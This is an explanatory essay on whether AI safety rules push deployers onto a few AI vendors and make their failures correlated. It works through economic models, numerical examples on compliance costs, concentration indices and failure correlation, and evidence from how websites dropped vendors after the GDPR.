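# Can AI safety regulation concentrate supply in a few vendors and make their customers fail together?

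## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI safety regulation consists of laws and official rules that require companies to test, document, monitor or report on their AI systems. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024. South Korea has adopted requirements for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors, and a California law, SB 53, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by an international group of experts, covers all three and notes that they are too recent for a detailed assessment of their effect on risk.

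Supporters of AI safety regulation expect it to make AI safer. Some critics expect a side effect that cancels some or all of that gain. They argue that large firms can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so regulation leaves the market to a few big AI companies on which everyone else depends. A failure at one of those companies then causes problems for all of its customers at once.

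Gensler and Bailey's *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) comes closest to a full published statement of this worry. It traces five pathways by which wide use of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, could make the financial system more fragile. Regulation is one of the five, according to a University of Hamburg summary (2021). Gary Gensler, then a professor at MIT, later chaired the main US securities regulator. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) summarized the regulatory pathway. If regulators control what AI systems may do, the systems become more likely to do the same thing at the same time, and firms become more likely to buy AI as a service from a few large providers with spotless reputations. Gensler and Bailey do not oppose regulation, and one of their remedies is "regulatory diversity", in which regulators offer several ways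 of meeting the same rule.

The strongest form of the claim is that AI safety rules can leave society less safe than it would be without them. The argument for this has three steps, and it fails if any of them is false.

1. The concentration link: safety rules push deployers towards a few large providers.
2. The correlation link: dependence on those few providers makes their customers fail together.
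3. The harm link: the harm from these joint failures outweighs the safety that the rules bring.

A provider is a company that develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI model or system in its own work or products.

### From the chip to the loan decision

Suppose a lender with 40 employees and $10 million in yearly revenue buys software to screen loan applications. The software reads an applicant's documents and returns a recommendation, and an employee makes the decision. The lender is a deployer, and it deals with one supplier, the software company, which has suppliers of its own.

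*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, divides the supply of AI into five layers. From bottom to top, they are computing power (mostly specialised chips), infrastructure (data centres and cloud services), data and the tools for handling it, models, and applications. The models that matter here are foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that many different applications use. The lender's software is an application. Each time an employee submits a loan file, the software sends it to a foundation model that another company developed, which runs in a data centre that may belong to a third company. The software company is therefore a provider to the lender and a deployer of another company's model.

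The same company can operate in several layers. Frost and colleagues find that Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are active in most or all of the five, as are the Chinese groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The lender could therefore rely on one of these groups at three layers without signing a contract with it. OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models but sell little computing power or cloud service to others.

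### What a rule costs, and who ends up paying

Compliance cost is what a firm spends to meet a rule, including staff, documents, tests, audits and legal advice. Part of it is fixed, meaning it does not grow with the amount a firm sells or uses, and the rest is variable. If F is the fixed cost, v the variable cost for each application and q the number of applications in a year, the cost per application is F/q + v, which falls as q grows because the fixed cost is spread over more applications. For example, with invented figures of $200,000 a year for an audit and legal work and $2 for logging and reviewing each file, a small lender with 10,000 applications pays $22 for each, while a bank with a million pays $2.20.

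*Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government, makes the same calculation with starker numbers. A $2 million compliance burden is 0.2% of revenue for a billion-dollar company and 20% for a start-up with $10 million. The percentages are correct, but they assume that both firms face the same bill. Legislators can narrow or close the gap by exempting small firms or scaling the duties to the risk. *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), a post on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, cites an estimate of $55 billion for the cost of California's privacy law and argues that rules which differ from state to state hit "little tech" hardest. That total does not show how much of the cost was fixed, and the argument depends on the fixed part.

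A safety rule can also concentrate supply even if the lender's own bill is small. A provider can do much of the testing and documentation once and spread the expense over thousands of customers. A lender that built its own model would bear all of F, while one that buys pays only a share, which shrinks as the provider grows. Checking a vendor also costs money whatever the size of the contract, so one vendor is cheaper to supervise than two. A sensible small firm may therefore respond to the rule by buying from the largest provider available and dropping its backup.

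### Counting vendors

Vendor concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The index ranges from near zero for a market of very many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Ten equal vendors give 1,000 and two equal vendors give 5,000. If one vendor has two thirds of the market and another has one third, the index is about 4,444 + 1,111 = 5,556.

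The index measures concentration at one layer of the AI supply chain at a time. If ten software companies each sell loan-screening tools to a tenth of all lenders, the HHI among them is 1,000, and the market looks healthy. But if all ten tools send their files to the same foundation model, the HHI one layer down is 10,000.

The HHI also does not measure how hard it is for customers to switch vendors, which could differ widely between two markets with the same HHI of 5,556. In the model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), switching costs weaken the market discipline that would otherwise push a vendor to fix its faults. A customer who finds a problem but cannot afford to switch has little leverage over the vendor.

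### Failing together

Failures are independent when one firm's failure does not change the probability that another will fail. They are correlated when firms tend to fail at the same time. Correlated risk is the risk that many organisations fail together from a common cause. A common-cause failure is an event in which one fault, attack, outage or decision disables or misleads many users at once.

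If each of a hundred small lenders has a 1% chance on any day that its screening tool fails, an average of one tool fails per day, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more tools fail on the same day is below one in ten million. If all hundred tools depend on a single system and on nothing else, then on average none fails on 99 days out of 100, and all of them fail on the remaining day. In general, with n firms, a failure chance p for each and a correlation ρ between the failures of any two, the variance of the number of failures is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With a hundred firms, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance almost eleven times as large as it would be if the failures were independent.

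Insurers care about this more than most because their business depends on pooling losses that do not all arrive at once. They call the danger of many losses arriving together *accumulation risk*. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, insurers would control this risk partly by excluding losses caused by a failure of the upstream model. If that becomes normal practice, our lender would be insured against its own mistakes but not against a model failure that breaks everybody's tool at once.

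The phrase "a few vendors" hides three different kinds of dependence, and each makes a different sort of failure common.

Lenders may use different models but buy them from the same company. A price rise, a change in the terms of service, the withdrawal of a product, a bankruptcy or a stolen administrator password at that company would affect all of them.

The lenders may instead share an underlying model, even though they buy from ten competing software companies. The common failure is then a wrong answer. If the model misreads a certain type of payslip, every lender turns down the same applicant. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation and warn that the quirks of one foundation model could pass into nearly every system built on it. An attacker who finds wording that fools the model could also use it against all ten products. These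 failures are hard to notice because the software keeps running. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) extends the hypothesis to separate models trained on the same data.

Rival companies' models can also run in the same cloud data centres, where an outage stops them all at once. The outage doesn't affect the quality of the answers that did arrive, and everyone can see that something has gone wrong.

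The distinction determines which failures a backup protects against. A second software vendor protects the lender if the first goes bankrupt. It doesn't protect against a wrong answer if both products use the same model, and a second model doesn't help in a cloud outage if both models run on the same cloud. The distinction also matters for regulation, because rules act on particular layers and could concentrate one without concentrating another. Duties on the developers of foundation models could reduce the number of models, and duties on loan screening could reduce the number of software vendors. Neither seems likely to affect the cloud market much.

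Shared tools can also do harm when nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that two firms can each have good reason to adopt the same, more accurate screening algorithm and still collectively make worse decisions than if each had relied on its own less accurate judgement.

### What "outweighs" means

Of the three links, people most often take the harm link for granted, but it does not follow from the other two. Suppose a safety rule cuts each lender's daily chance of failure from 1% to 0.2%, and in doing so moves all hundred lenders onto one system. The average number of lender failures falls from one a day to one every five days. If damage is proportional to the number of lenders that are down, the rule cuts average damage to a fifth, whether or not the lenders fail together.

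Whether lenders fail together matters if damage grows faster than the number of failures. That is plausible for lending, because an applicant who gets no answer from one firm can normally try another, but not if all of them are down. If damage grows with the square of the number of lenders affected, the expected daily damage is about 2 units under the old arrangement and 20 under the new one, so the rule makes things ten times worse. This calculation uses the same failure rates as the earlier one. The conclusion therefore depends on how damage grows with the number of failures, and on whether the rule makes failures rarer, by how much and for whom.

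### Who argues what

Few people accept all three links at once. R Street's article argues for the concentration link with figures on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and on US banking and food safety laws. The harms it names are reduced competition, higher prices and less innovation, and it doesn't mention joint failure. R Street regards large firms' lobbying for rules, such as OpenAI's call for AI licensing before Congress in 2023, as rational business strategy and not sinister. It prefers clear liability standards to mandatory compliance departments.

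Many economists think AI supply would be concentrated with or without safety rules. Korinek and Vipra, in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, attribute this to high training costs and the very low cost of serving each extra user. Frost and colleagues add the savings from operating in several layers of the AI supply chain at once. If they are right, regulation could affect market structure, but too little to matter.

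Financial supervisors largely take the concentration as given and try to manage its effects. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does this for technology suppliers to finance. The UK has a regime for critical third parties, which are outside technology suppliers that the Treasury designates because many firms depend on them. Financial supervisors then oversee these suppliers directly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats dependence on a few cloud and model providers as a separate risk from AI agents that all behave alike, and finds that DORA only partially addresses it. The supervisors' case rests on the correlation link. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that each firm's choice of a popular provider is reasonable on its own, but no single firm can see how exposed the sector has become.

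### What a test has to show

No single study covers the whole chain, and the evidence comes in several kinds because each link needs a different sort of proof.

A good test of whether regulation concentrates supply compares firms under a rule with similar firms outside it. A rise in concentration after the rule arrived is not enough evidence, because AI markets were already becoming more concentrated. AI rules are too new to allow many such comparisons, so researchers use evidence from privacy law and older certified industries. They also have to count the firms that disappeared or never started. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* warns of survival bias here, because only successful firms last long enough to be observed.

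The correlation link should be tested by comparing customers who share a provider with customers who do not. Failures in the second group will not be fully independent either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses, and any such overlap is a reason not to attribute all of the correlation to the shared vendor. Experiments on model errors can measure this overlap, while outage records are better suited to failures of companies and clouds.

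Testing the harm link requires measuring, in the same units, the harm that regulation prevents and the harm from customers failing together. This link has the thinnest evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no established method for modelling the impact of a single point of failure in AI. The 2026 edition describes the evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice as limited.

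## What economic models predict

AI rules are so new that arguments about their effect on concentration still rely heavily on economic models. Researchers can use these models to identify the quantities that affect the number of AI providers, and they can already measure some of them. The models cannot show how many providers there will be in 2030.

### Fixed costs and the choice to build or buy

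Suppose, for illustration, that a safety rule costs every firm that runs its own AI model €200,000 a year, whatever its size. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that takes in €2 million and 0.1% for one that takes in €200 million. If both firms kept 15% of their revenue as profit before the rule, it takes two thirds of the small firm's €300,000 profit and less than 1% of the large firm's €30 million. The small firm will struggle to pass the cost on, because its customers can switch to the large firm, which hardly needs to raise its prices.

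Instead of closing, the small firm can stop running its own model and buy from a provider that has already paid for compliance. Suppose running its own model saves it €0.002 per query compared with buying. To cover the €200,000 compliance cost, it would need 200,000 / 0.002 = 100 million queries a year, or about 274,000 a day. Below that volume, buying is cheaper. Even the bank in the earlier example, with a million loan applications a year, would have to send its model 100 queries per application to reach that volume.

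Most firms that run their own model also pay for engineers and servers. If F is the yearly compliance cost, G the other yearly fixed costs and s the saving per query, a firm breaks even at (F + G)/s queries a year. With F at €200,000, s at €0.002 and G at €1 million, the rule raises the break-even volume from 500 million to 600 million queries a year, so it changes the decision only for firms between those two volumes. If G is close to zero, it changes the decision for nearly every firm below 100 million.

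Economists who expect AI supply to concentrate with or without rules are in effect claiming that a firm's other fixed costs, G, are much larger than its fixed compliance cost, F. That seems right for companies that train foundation models. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, cite an estimate of over $100 million for training a model on the scale of GPT-4, and another €200,000 for compliance would not change such a company's plans. The claim is much less obviously true of a firm that downloads a small open model, adapts it and runs it on rented machines. That firm's other fixed costs may be no larger than its compliance cost, so a uniform rule could have its biggest effect on the firms least dependent on the large providers.

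Buying from providers does not by itself concentrate the market, since a thousand firms could buy from fifty small providers. But providers also spread fixed costs over their queries, so larger ones pay less per query. A €200,000 bill comes to €0.00002 a query for a provider that serves 10 billion queries a year, and €0.002, a hundred times as much, for one that serves 100 million. Economists who studied the GDPR modelled websites' choice of technology vendors in a similar way.

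The example assumes that every firm faces the same compliance cost if it builds and none if it buys. Researchers can test both assumptions with surveys and company accounts. If a buyer still has to spend €50,000 a year checking its vendor, the rule adds only €150,000 to the cost of building relative to buying, and the break-even volume falls to 75 million queries. The size of the compliance cost is also uncertain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews research on the GDPR and puts the rise in firms' total production costs at only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. Those figures are averages, and the review identifies as the robust finding that small firms bore more of the cost.

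### Exemptions for small firms

Legislators can also change which companies bear the costs of regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends following India's data protection law, which reserves the heaviest duties for companies the government designates as "significant". This works only if the government uses its designation power for that purpose, and the review raises the concern that it might use the power for other purposes.

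Exempting firms below a revenue threshold would spare them the burden and protect them from large firms, but it would also discourage them from growing into rivals. Suppose the €200,000 duty starts at €10 million in revenue. A firm that keeps 15% of each extra euro would need about €1.3 million of extra revenue to recover that cost, so a firm that expects to reach €10.5 million might prefer to stop at €9.9 million. If many firms do this, an unusual number of them should have revenue just under €10 million. A duty that rises gradually with revenue would avoid most of this problem.

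### Certificates that help unknown vendors

Rules can also make a market less concentrated. A start-up with a safe but unknown model has trouble proving that it is safe, so a cautious buyer will choose a famous company. If a public certificate solves that problem, it helps the start-up more than the famous company.

The theory goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example. The quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every sale would leave both sides better off, but only the owner knows x. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys. If buyers could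 see quality, all the cars would sell and the average gain would be 0.5 per car.

A minimum standard can revive such a market. To extend Akerlof's numerical example, suppose an inspector bars every car with a quality below two thirds. At a price of 2, all the remaining owners are willing to sell, and the average car has a quality of 1.33, which is worth 2 to a buyer. Two thirds of the cars change hands, and the gain is 0.44 per car in the original stock, most of the gain possible with perfect information. If the minimum is one third, the gain is only 0.11, because buyers still distrust most of the cars on offer. If it is 1.5, the gain is 0.22, because the standard excludes three quarters of the cars, including many that buyers wanted. A standard can therefore be too lax or too strict, but only one that is too strict leaves buyers with few suppliers.

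Leland's 1979 study of minimum standards in general found that they raise welfare in a number of cases, though they are usually not the best possible solution. It also found that standards are likely to be too high if the profession or industry writes them itself. This matters for AI because *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* cites research showing that the EU AI Act leaves much of the detail to standards bodies that vendors influence.

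Later work has narrowed Leland's case for standards. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agrees that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. But under a different assumption, that suppliers' opportunity costs decrease, quality is no longer undersupplied in general and licensing no longer always helps. The economist Jonathan Berk is more sceptical. He argues that prices in a market with charlatans already reflect the risk of hiring one, and that standards that force the charlatans out reduce competition and raise prices (Stanford GSB, 2018). In his model, even publishing information about quality leaves consumers worse off.

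Akerlof also argued that private institutions may arise to vouch for quality, but that power can concentrate in them because they are large by nature. Without a public certificate, AI buyers may therefore rely on the reputations of a few companies, which is the same outcome that critics of regulation fear a certificate would cause.

The argument for certificates holds only if they measure what buyers care about. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, by Burnat and Davidson, models a vendor that must meet a visible minimum, such as a set of documents and standard tests, before anyone will buy. In the model, the vendor meets exactly that minimum and sets its actual safety work separately, according to how likely it is to be caught and punished. Such a certificate admits any vendor that can afford the paperwork, so it does little for a start-up whose only advantage is a safer model. Researchers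 could check which effect dominates by comparing new vendors' share of sales before and after a certificate is introduced, and by testing whether certified products cause fewer incidents.

### Duties on the provider or on the deployer

The effect of a rule also depends on which layer of the supply chain has to comply. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it to one use, such as loan screening. The provider first chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist then adds more. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety, and each pays for the safety it adds. The regulator can set a minimum level for either of them or for both.

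The table shows the simplest version of the model, with invented numbers. Revenue is twice the final safety level, the two firms split it equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. In the full model, the firms bargain over the split.

| Rule | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
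| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Provider must reach 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 1.05 |
| Provider must reach 1, specialist 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second row shows the backfiring effect named in the paper's title. Without a rule, the provider invests in safety because the specialist will add only 0.5 of its own. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.9 whatever it receives from the provider, the provider can invest nothing and the final product will still reach 0.9. Safety ends up lower than with no rule. Any minimum between 0.75 and 1 has that effect in this example. Laufer and colleagues give their own numerical example with three specialists, in which a rule on the specialists alone lowers safety for two of them.

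The last column is relevant to concentration. A weak rule on the specialist takes away nearly all of its profit, and an additional modest fixed cost would drive it out of business. A rule on the provider raises the specialist's profit, because the provider then does work that benefits the specialist. Suitable rules on both make both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

This result supports the idea that upstream duties spare small deployers, but it doesn't show whether those duties reduce the number of providers, because the model has only one. A direct test would check whether providers cut back their own safety work when the law places new duties on their customers. That would require data on providers' spending or repeated tests of their models, and providers control most of that information.

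### Pricing between a provider and its customers

Qian and colleagues look at the same two layers from the side of prices. Their model has one provider, two rival firms that build competing products on the provider's model (two legal assistants, say), and consumers. It runs in four stages:

1. The provider sets two prices: p_F for fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on a customer's own data, and p_I for each use of the model afterwards.
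2. Each firm decides how much data, V, to use for fine-tuning. Its product then has quality q = α + V, where α is the quality of the provider's basic model.
3. The firms see each other's quality and set their own prices.
4. Consumers buy.

Demand for firm i, whose rival is firm j, is 1 − p_i − θ_p(p_i − p_j) + q_i + θ_q(q_i − q_j). The number θ_p measures how readily customers switch to a cheaper rival, and θ_q how readily they switch to a better one. The provider pays for the computing power used in fine-tuning, and the firms pay for the labour used to prepare the data. Both costs grow with the square of V.

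A government can intervene in three ways. It can increase price competition (raising θ_p), for instance by requiring clear prices. It can increase quality competition (raising θ_q), for instance by punishing false claims about AI products. Or it can subsidise computing power.

| Intervention | Consumers | The two firms | The provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| More price competition | Gain only if computing or data preparation is expensive | May gain | Loses if quality competition is already strong, otherwise gains |
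| More quality competition | Always gain | Always lose | Always gains |
| Computing subsidy | Always gain, but by more than the subsidy costs only if computing and data preparation are cheap | Lose if computing is expensive, otherwise gain | Always gains |

In this model, price competition can hurt consumers. When firms have to cut prices, they earn less from each extra customer, so they spend less on improving the product. The provider responds by making fine-tuning cheaper, which pushes quality back up. If costs are low, the drop in firms' spending outweighs the provider's response, and consumers get a cheaper but worse product that leaves them worse off. As computing gets cheaper, price rules that used to help may therefore stop helping, and subsidies that used to waste money may become worthwhile.

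None of these interventions is a safety rule. The model includes no compliance costs or measure of safety, and firms cannot enter or leave the market. It assumes a single provider, so it cannot predict whether regulation would produce one.

The most useful result on concentration is in the row on quality competition. Rules that force companies to be honest about quality, the model's closest equivalent to a transparency duty for AI, help consumers and raise the provider's profit at the expense of the firms that build on its technology. In a real market, some of those firms might then leave, which would concentrate the application layer, but the model doesn't cover that step. Economists could test it by tracking application firms' margins, and what providers charge them, before and after a disclosure rule.

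### Safer firms, riskier group

The best-known model of correlated failure comes from banking. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) models banks that choose how to spread their money over different assets. Diversifying lowers a bank's own chance of failure, but if many banks end up with the same diversified portfolio, the chance that many fail at once can rise.

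An invented example with two banks and two assets shows how diversification can make each bank safer but make both more likely to fail together. Each asset has a 5% chance in any year of losing half its value and a 1% chance of losing all of it, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 40% of its money. If each bank puts everything into a different asset, each has a 6% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.36%. If each bank instead splits its money equally between the two assets, it loses only a quarter of its money when one asset halves, and survives. It fails only if one asset becomes worthless or both halve, which has a probability of 2.24%. But because the banks now hold the same assets, they always fail together, so the probability of a double failure is more than six times higher.

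With these numbers, splitting the money is better for society unless a double failure does more than six times the damage of a single one. A supervisor who examines one bank at a time will approve of splitting either way.

In the paper, the banks become alike through their own sensible choices, without any rule requiring it. A rule that rewards each firm for its own safety would push in the same direction, which is how AI safety rules might create the problem. If every lender must show that it chose a well-tested model, and one model is the best tested, every lender will choose it. Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying differently from one another.

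The model assumes that damage grows faster than the number of failed banks, and that the regulator can see what each bank holds. Bank supervisors can get this information from the banks' own reports. The equivalent for AI would be a record of which model each firm uses. Beale and colleagues find that the expected cost of joint failures in their model systems depends largely on the banks' overall exposure to risk and how diverse their holdings are.

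### Sharing a better algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, in a model of hiring, that firms can be worse off when they share a more accurate algorithm. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, with errors independent of the other firm's, or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's ranking has fewer errors, but if both firms buy it, they get the same one.

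The argument depends mostly on the firm that picks second. If both firms use the vendor, the second firm gets the vendor's runner-up. If the second firm uses its own staff instead, it gets a separate opinion about which remaining candidate is best.

The theorem has two conditions. First, a second opinion must have value, meaning that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on the same list. Second, a firm must do better when its rival's ranking is worse, because the rival then leaves more good candidates behind.

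If a vendor is exactly as accurate as a firm's own staff, a firm whose rival uses the vendor prefers its staff, because it values an independent opinion. As the vendor improves, it reaches an accuracy at which the firm does equally well with either, given that its rival uses the vendor. At that point, both firms do worse using the vendor than they would if both used their staff, because each would then face a less accurate rival. If the vendor is slightly more accurate still, each firm strictly prefers to buy, whatever the other does, and both still end up worse off than if both had used their staff.

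The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are small. In an example with three candidates, the firms together lose about 4% of the value of their hires. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The losses occur only when the vendor is better than the staff, but not much better. They also depend on how errors arise. Under one standard theory of how people rank things, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one simulation with 15 candidates, the second firm did better with the shared ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

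Later work has mostly been reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) find that shared algorithms are less of a problem than critics have supposed. They accept that several algorithms together contain more information than one of the same quality, but argue that a vendor could combine them into a single algorithm that does at least as well as the variety it replaced. They are unsure whether that is practical.

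Hedden and Raghavan also respond to the worry that a person rejected by one firm's algorithm will be rejected everywhere. They argue that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people miss out however many algorithms there are. This is convincing for jobs but less so for loans, because the number of loans isn't fixed and a lender can approve everyone who scores above its cut-off. Hedden and Raghavan grant that with a fixed cut-off an applicant has a better chance when firms use different algorithms, but they object that this assumes more jobs are available. In lending, more loans may well be available. If each of ten independent lenders wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, almost every good applicant gets a loan somewhere, whereas ten lenders that share one algorithm all reject the same 10%.

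Researchers can test most of what these models assume. They can check whether two firms' errors are independent, how much more accurate the shared tool is, and whether the number of places is fixed. Only checking for independent errors needs data from several firms at once.

### How reliable a shared vendor has to be

In an earlier example, a hundred lenders that had each failed separately on 1% of days moved onto one system that failed on 0.2% of days. If damage grows with the square of the number of lenders down, their expected damage after the move was about ten times as high. To break even, the shared system would have to fail on only about 0.02% of days.

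Suppose harm is the square of N, the number of firms that fail on a given day. If 100 firms fail independently with a probability of 1%, N has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.99. Expected harm is the variance plus the square of the mean, or 1.99. If all 100 depend on one vendor that fails with probability p, N is either 0 or 100, and expected harm is 10,000p. The two are equal when p is about 0.02%, so the shared vendor has to fail about fifty times less often than the independent firms to keep expected harm the same. That is one day in about fourteen years, compared with three or four days a year for each independent firm.

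The requirement is easier to meet with five independent vendors serving 20 clients each. Expected harm is then 400 times the average squared number of vendors that fail, and the break-even probability is about 0.1%, ten times lower than 1%. At that probability, each vendor would fail on average one day in a little under three years.

These results depend on how quickly harm grows with the number of firms that fail. If harm is proportional to that number, expected harm is 1 for the independent firms and 100p for the shared vendor, so sharing reduces expected harm whenever p is below 1%, however many vendors there are. The table gives the highest daily failure probability at which sharing is no worse than failing separately.

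| Harm grows with | One vendor for 100 firms | Five vendors, 20 firms each |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1% | 1% |
| N to the power 1.5 | 0.14% | 0.30% |
| N² | 0.020% | 0.10% |
| N³ | 0.0005% | 0.012% |

The exponent affects the result far more than any other input, and nobody knows the right value for AI. It probably differs by use. If a hundred marketing teams lose their writing assistant for a day, the harm is roughly a hundred times what it would be for one team. If a hundred hospitals lose the same triage tool, the harm could be much more than a hundred times as great, because patients cannot go to the next hospital. Researchers could estimate the exponent by comparing the cost of outages that hit a few firms with the cost of outages that hit many.

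With 100 equal customers, a vendor's number of customers is also its market share in per cent. So when harm grows with the square of the number of customers affected, expected harm from rare, independent failures is close to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index multiplied by the failure probability. The index is 10,000 for one vendor, 2,000 for five equal vendors, and 5,556 for two vendors with two thirds and one third of the customers. In the last case, the break-even probability is about 0.036%. With any other exponent, the index is only a rough guide to expected harm.

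Having several vendors helps less when their failures are correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two of the five vendors, expected harm is roughly 1 + 4ρ times what it would be if they were independent. At a correlation of 0.25 it doubles, so each vendor has to get its chance of failure down to about 0.05% instead of 0.1%, and customers are about as well protected as they would be by two and a half independent vendors. At a correlation of 1, the five behave like a single vendor. Vendors that build on the same foundation model will tend to fail together. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) proposes testing this for insurers by running the same portfolios through the shared model and through separately trained alternatives, with everything else held constant, and measuring how much the dependence between the insurers' results changes. The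 same test would suit other industries. The paper also points out that when the provider fixes a fault, every insurer that adopts the new version gets the fix, a benefit of sharing that the calculation above leaves out.

Two other assumptions bias the calculation against the shared vendor. The first is that the 100 firms failed independently before the rule. If the correlation between their failures was already 0.1, perhaps because they ran similar software on the same cloud, their expected harm was about 11.8 instead of 1.99, and the shared vendor needs to be only eight or nine times as reliable as they were to break even. The second is that all of a vendor's customers fail when it does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most application developers keep "hot backups", systems from other providers that can take over at once. If 70 of the 100 firms have a working backup, a vendor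 failure takes down only 30, and the break-even probability rises from 0.02% to about 0.22%. The higher figure applies to outages but not to wrong answers, because customers may not notice them and switch to the backup.

A vendor that supplies everyone may also have less reason to be careful. In Burnat and Davidson's model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, locked-in customers monitor their vendor less, and the vendor does less to prevent harm. In the model's worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor takes no precautions. It is 37% when switching is very costly and there are no independent audits. Making switching easier lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits as well lowers it to zero.

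The numbers are invented, but researchers can test the mechanism by comparing how closely customers monitor vendors that are easy to leave and vendors that are hard to leave. The mechanism also implies that a shared vendor's reliability depends partly on how regulators treat it. A rule that concentrates supply but requires only paperwork would leave customers with a dominant vendor that has little reason to improve. The same concentration with real audits might produce a vendor that meets the fiftyfold threshold.

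## Natural experiments from the GDPR

The models in the previous section rest on assumptions about how firms react when a rule makes a supplier costlier or riskier to use. Researchers can check some of these assumptions against the GDPR, which raised the legal risk of using certain suppliers for many firms on a single day. The EU passed the law in April 2016 and gave firms until 25 May 2018 to comply. Since then, firms have had to limit the personal data they collect, keep it secure, report breaches, and respond to people who ask to see, correct or delete their data. Personal data includes IP addresses and the identifiers in browser cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. The law also binds firms outside the EU that target people inside it. The maximum fine is the greater of €20 million and 4% of a firm's yearly worldwide revenue.

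Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors, host videos or add social media sharing buttons, and many of these vendors receive visitor data. After the deadline, a website needed a legal basis to share that data, normally the visitor's consent, and it shared responsibility for what the vendor did with it. Dropping a vendor was the simplest way to reduce the legal risk.

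Economists have measured this reaction better than any other case in which a rule changed firms' choice of vendor, mainly because outsiders can see which vendors a website uses. A browser loading a page also contacts the vendors' servers, so anyone who loads the same page before and after the deadline can list the vendors the site dropped. Nobody keeps a comparable public list of the AI models behind lenders' software.

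### Which vendors websites dropped

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, started from the 2,000 most visited sites in each of the 28 EU countries, the US, Canada and the world, and scanned 27,303 of them. Their software loaded each site up to 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded the outside companies that each page contacted.

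Just before the deadline, the average site used 14.5 vendors. A week after the deadline it used 12.4, 15% fewer, and three quarters of that drop came in the first few days. Advertising vendors lost the most, about 24% of their links with websites.

The researchers found that when sites using both the leading vendor in a category and a rival dropped one of the two, they usually kept the leader. In advertising, 98.9% of these sites kept Google. The share was 93.5% for Google Analytics, which counts visitors, and 87.2% for Facebook among social media vendors. As a result, the HHI rose in all the large categories.

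| Market | HHI before the deadline | One week after | Change after one week | Change by December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Visitor measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Website security | 8,926 | 9,722 | +8.9% | +5.5% |

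The index can fall even when firms cut vendors. Websites dropped vendors in two small categories, customer-service chat and "native" advertising that imitates a site's own articles, and the index fell in both.

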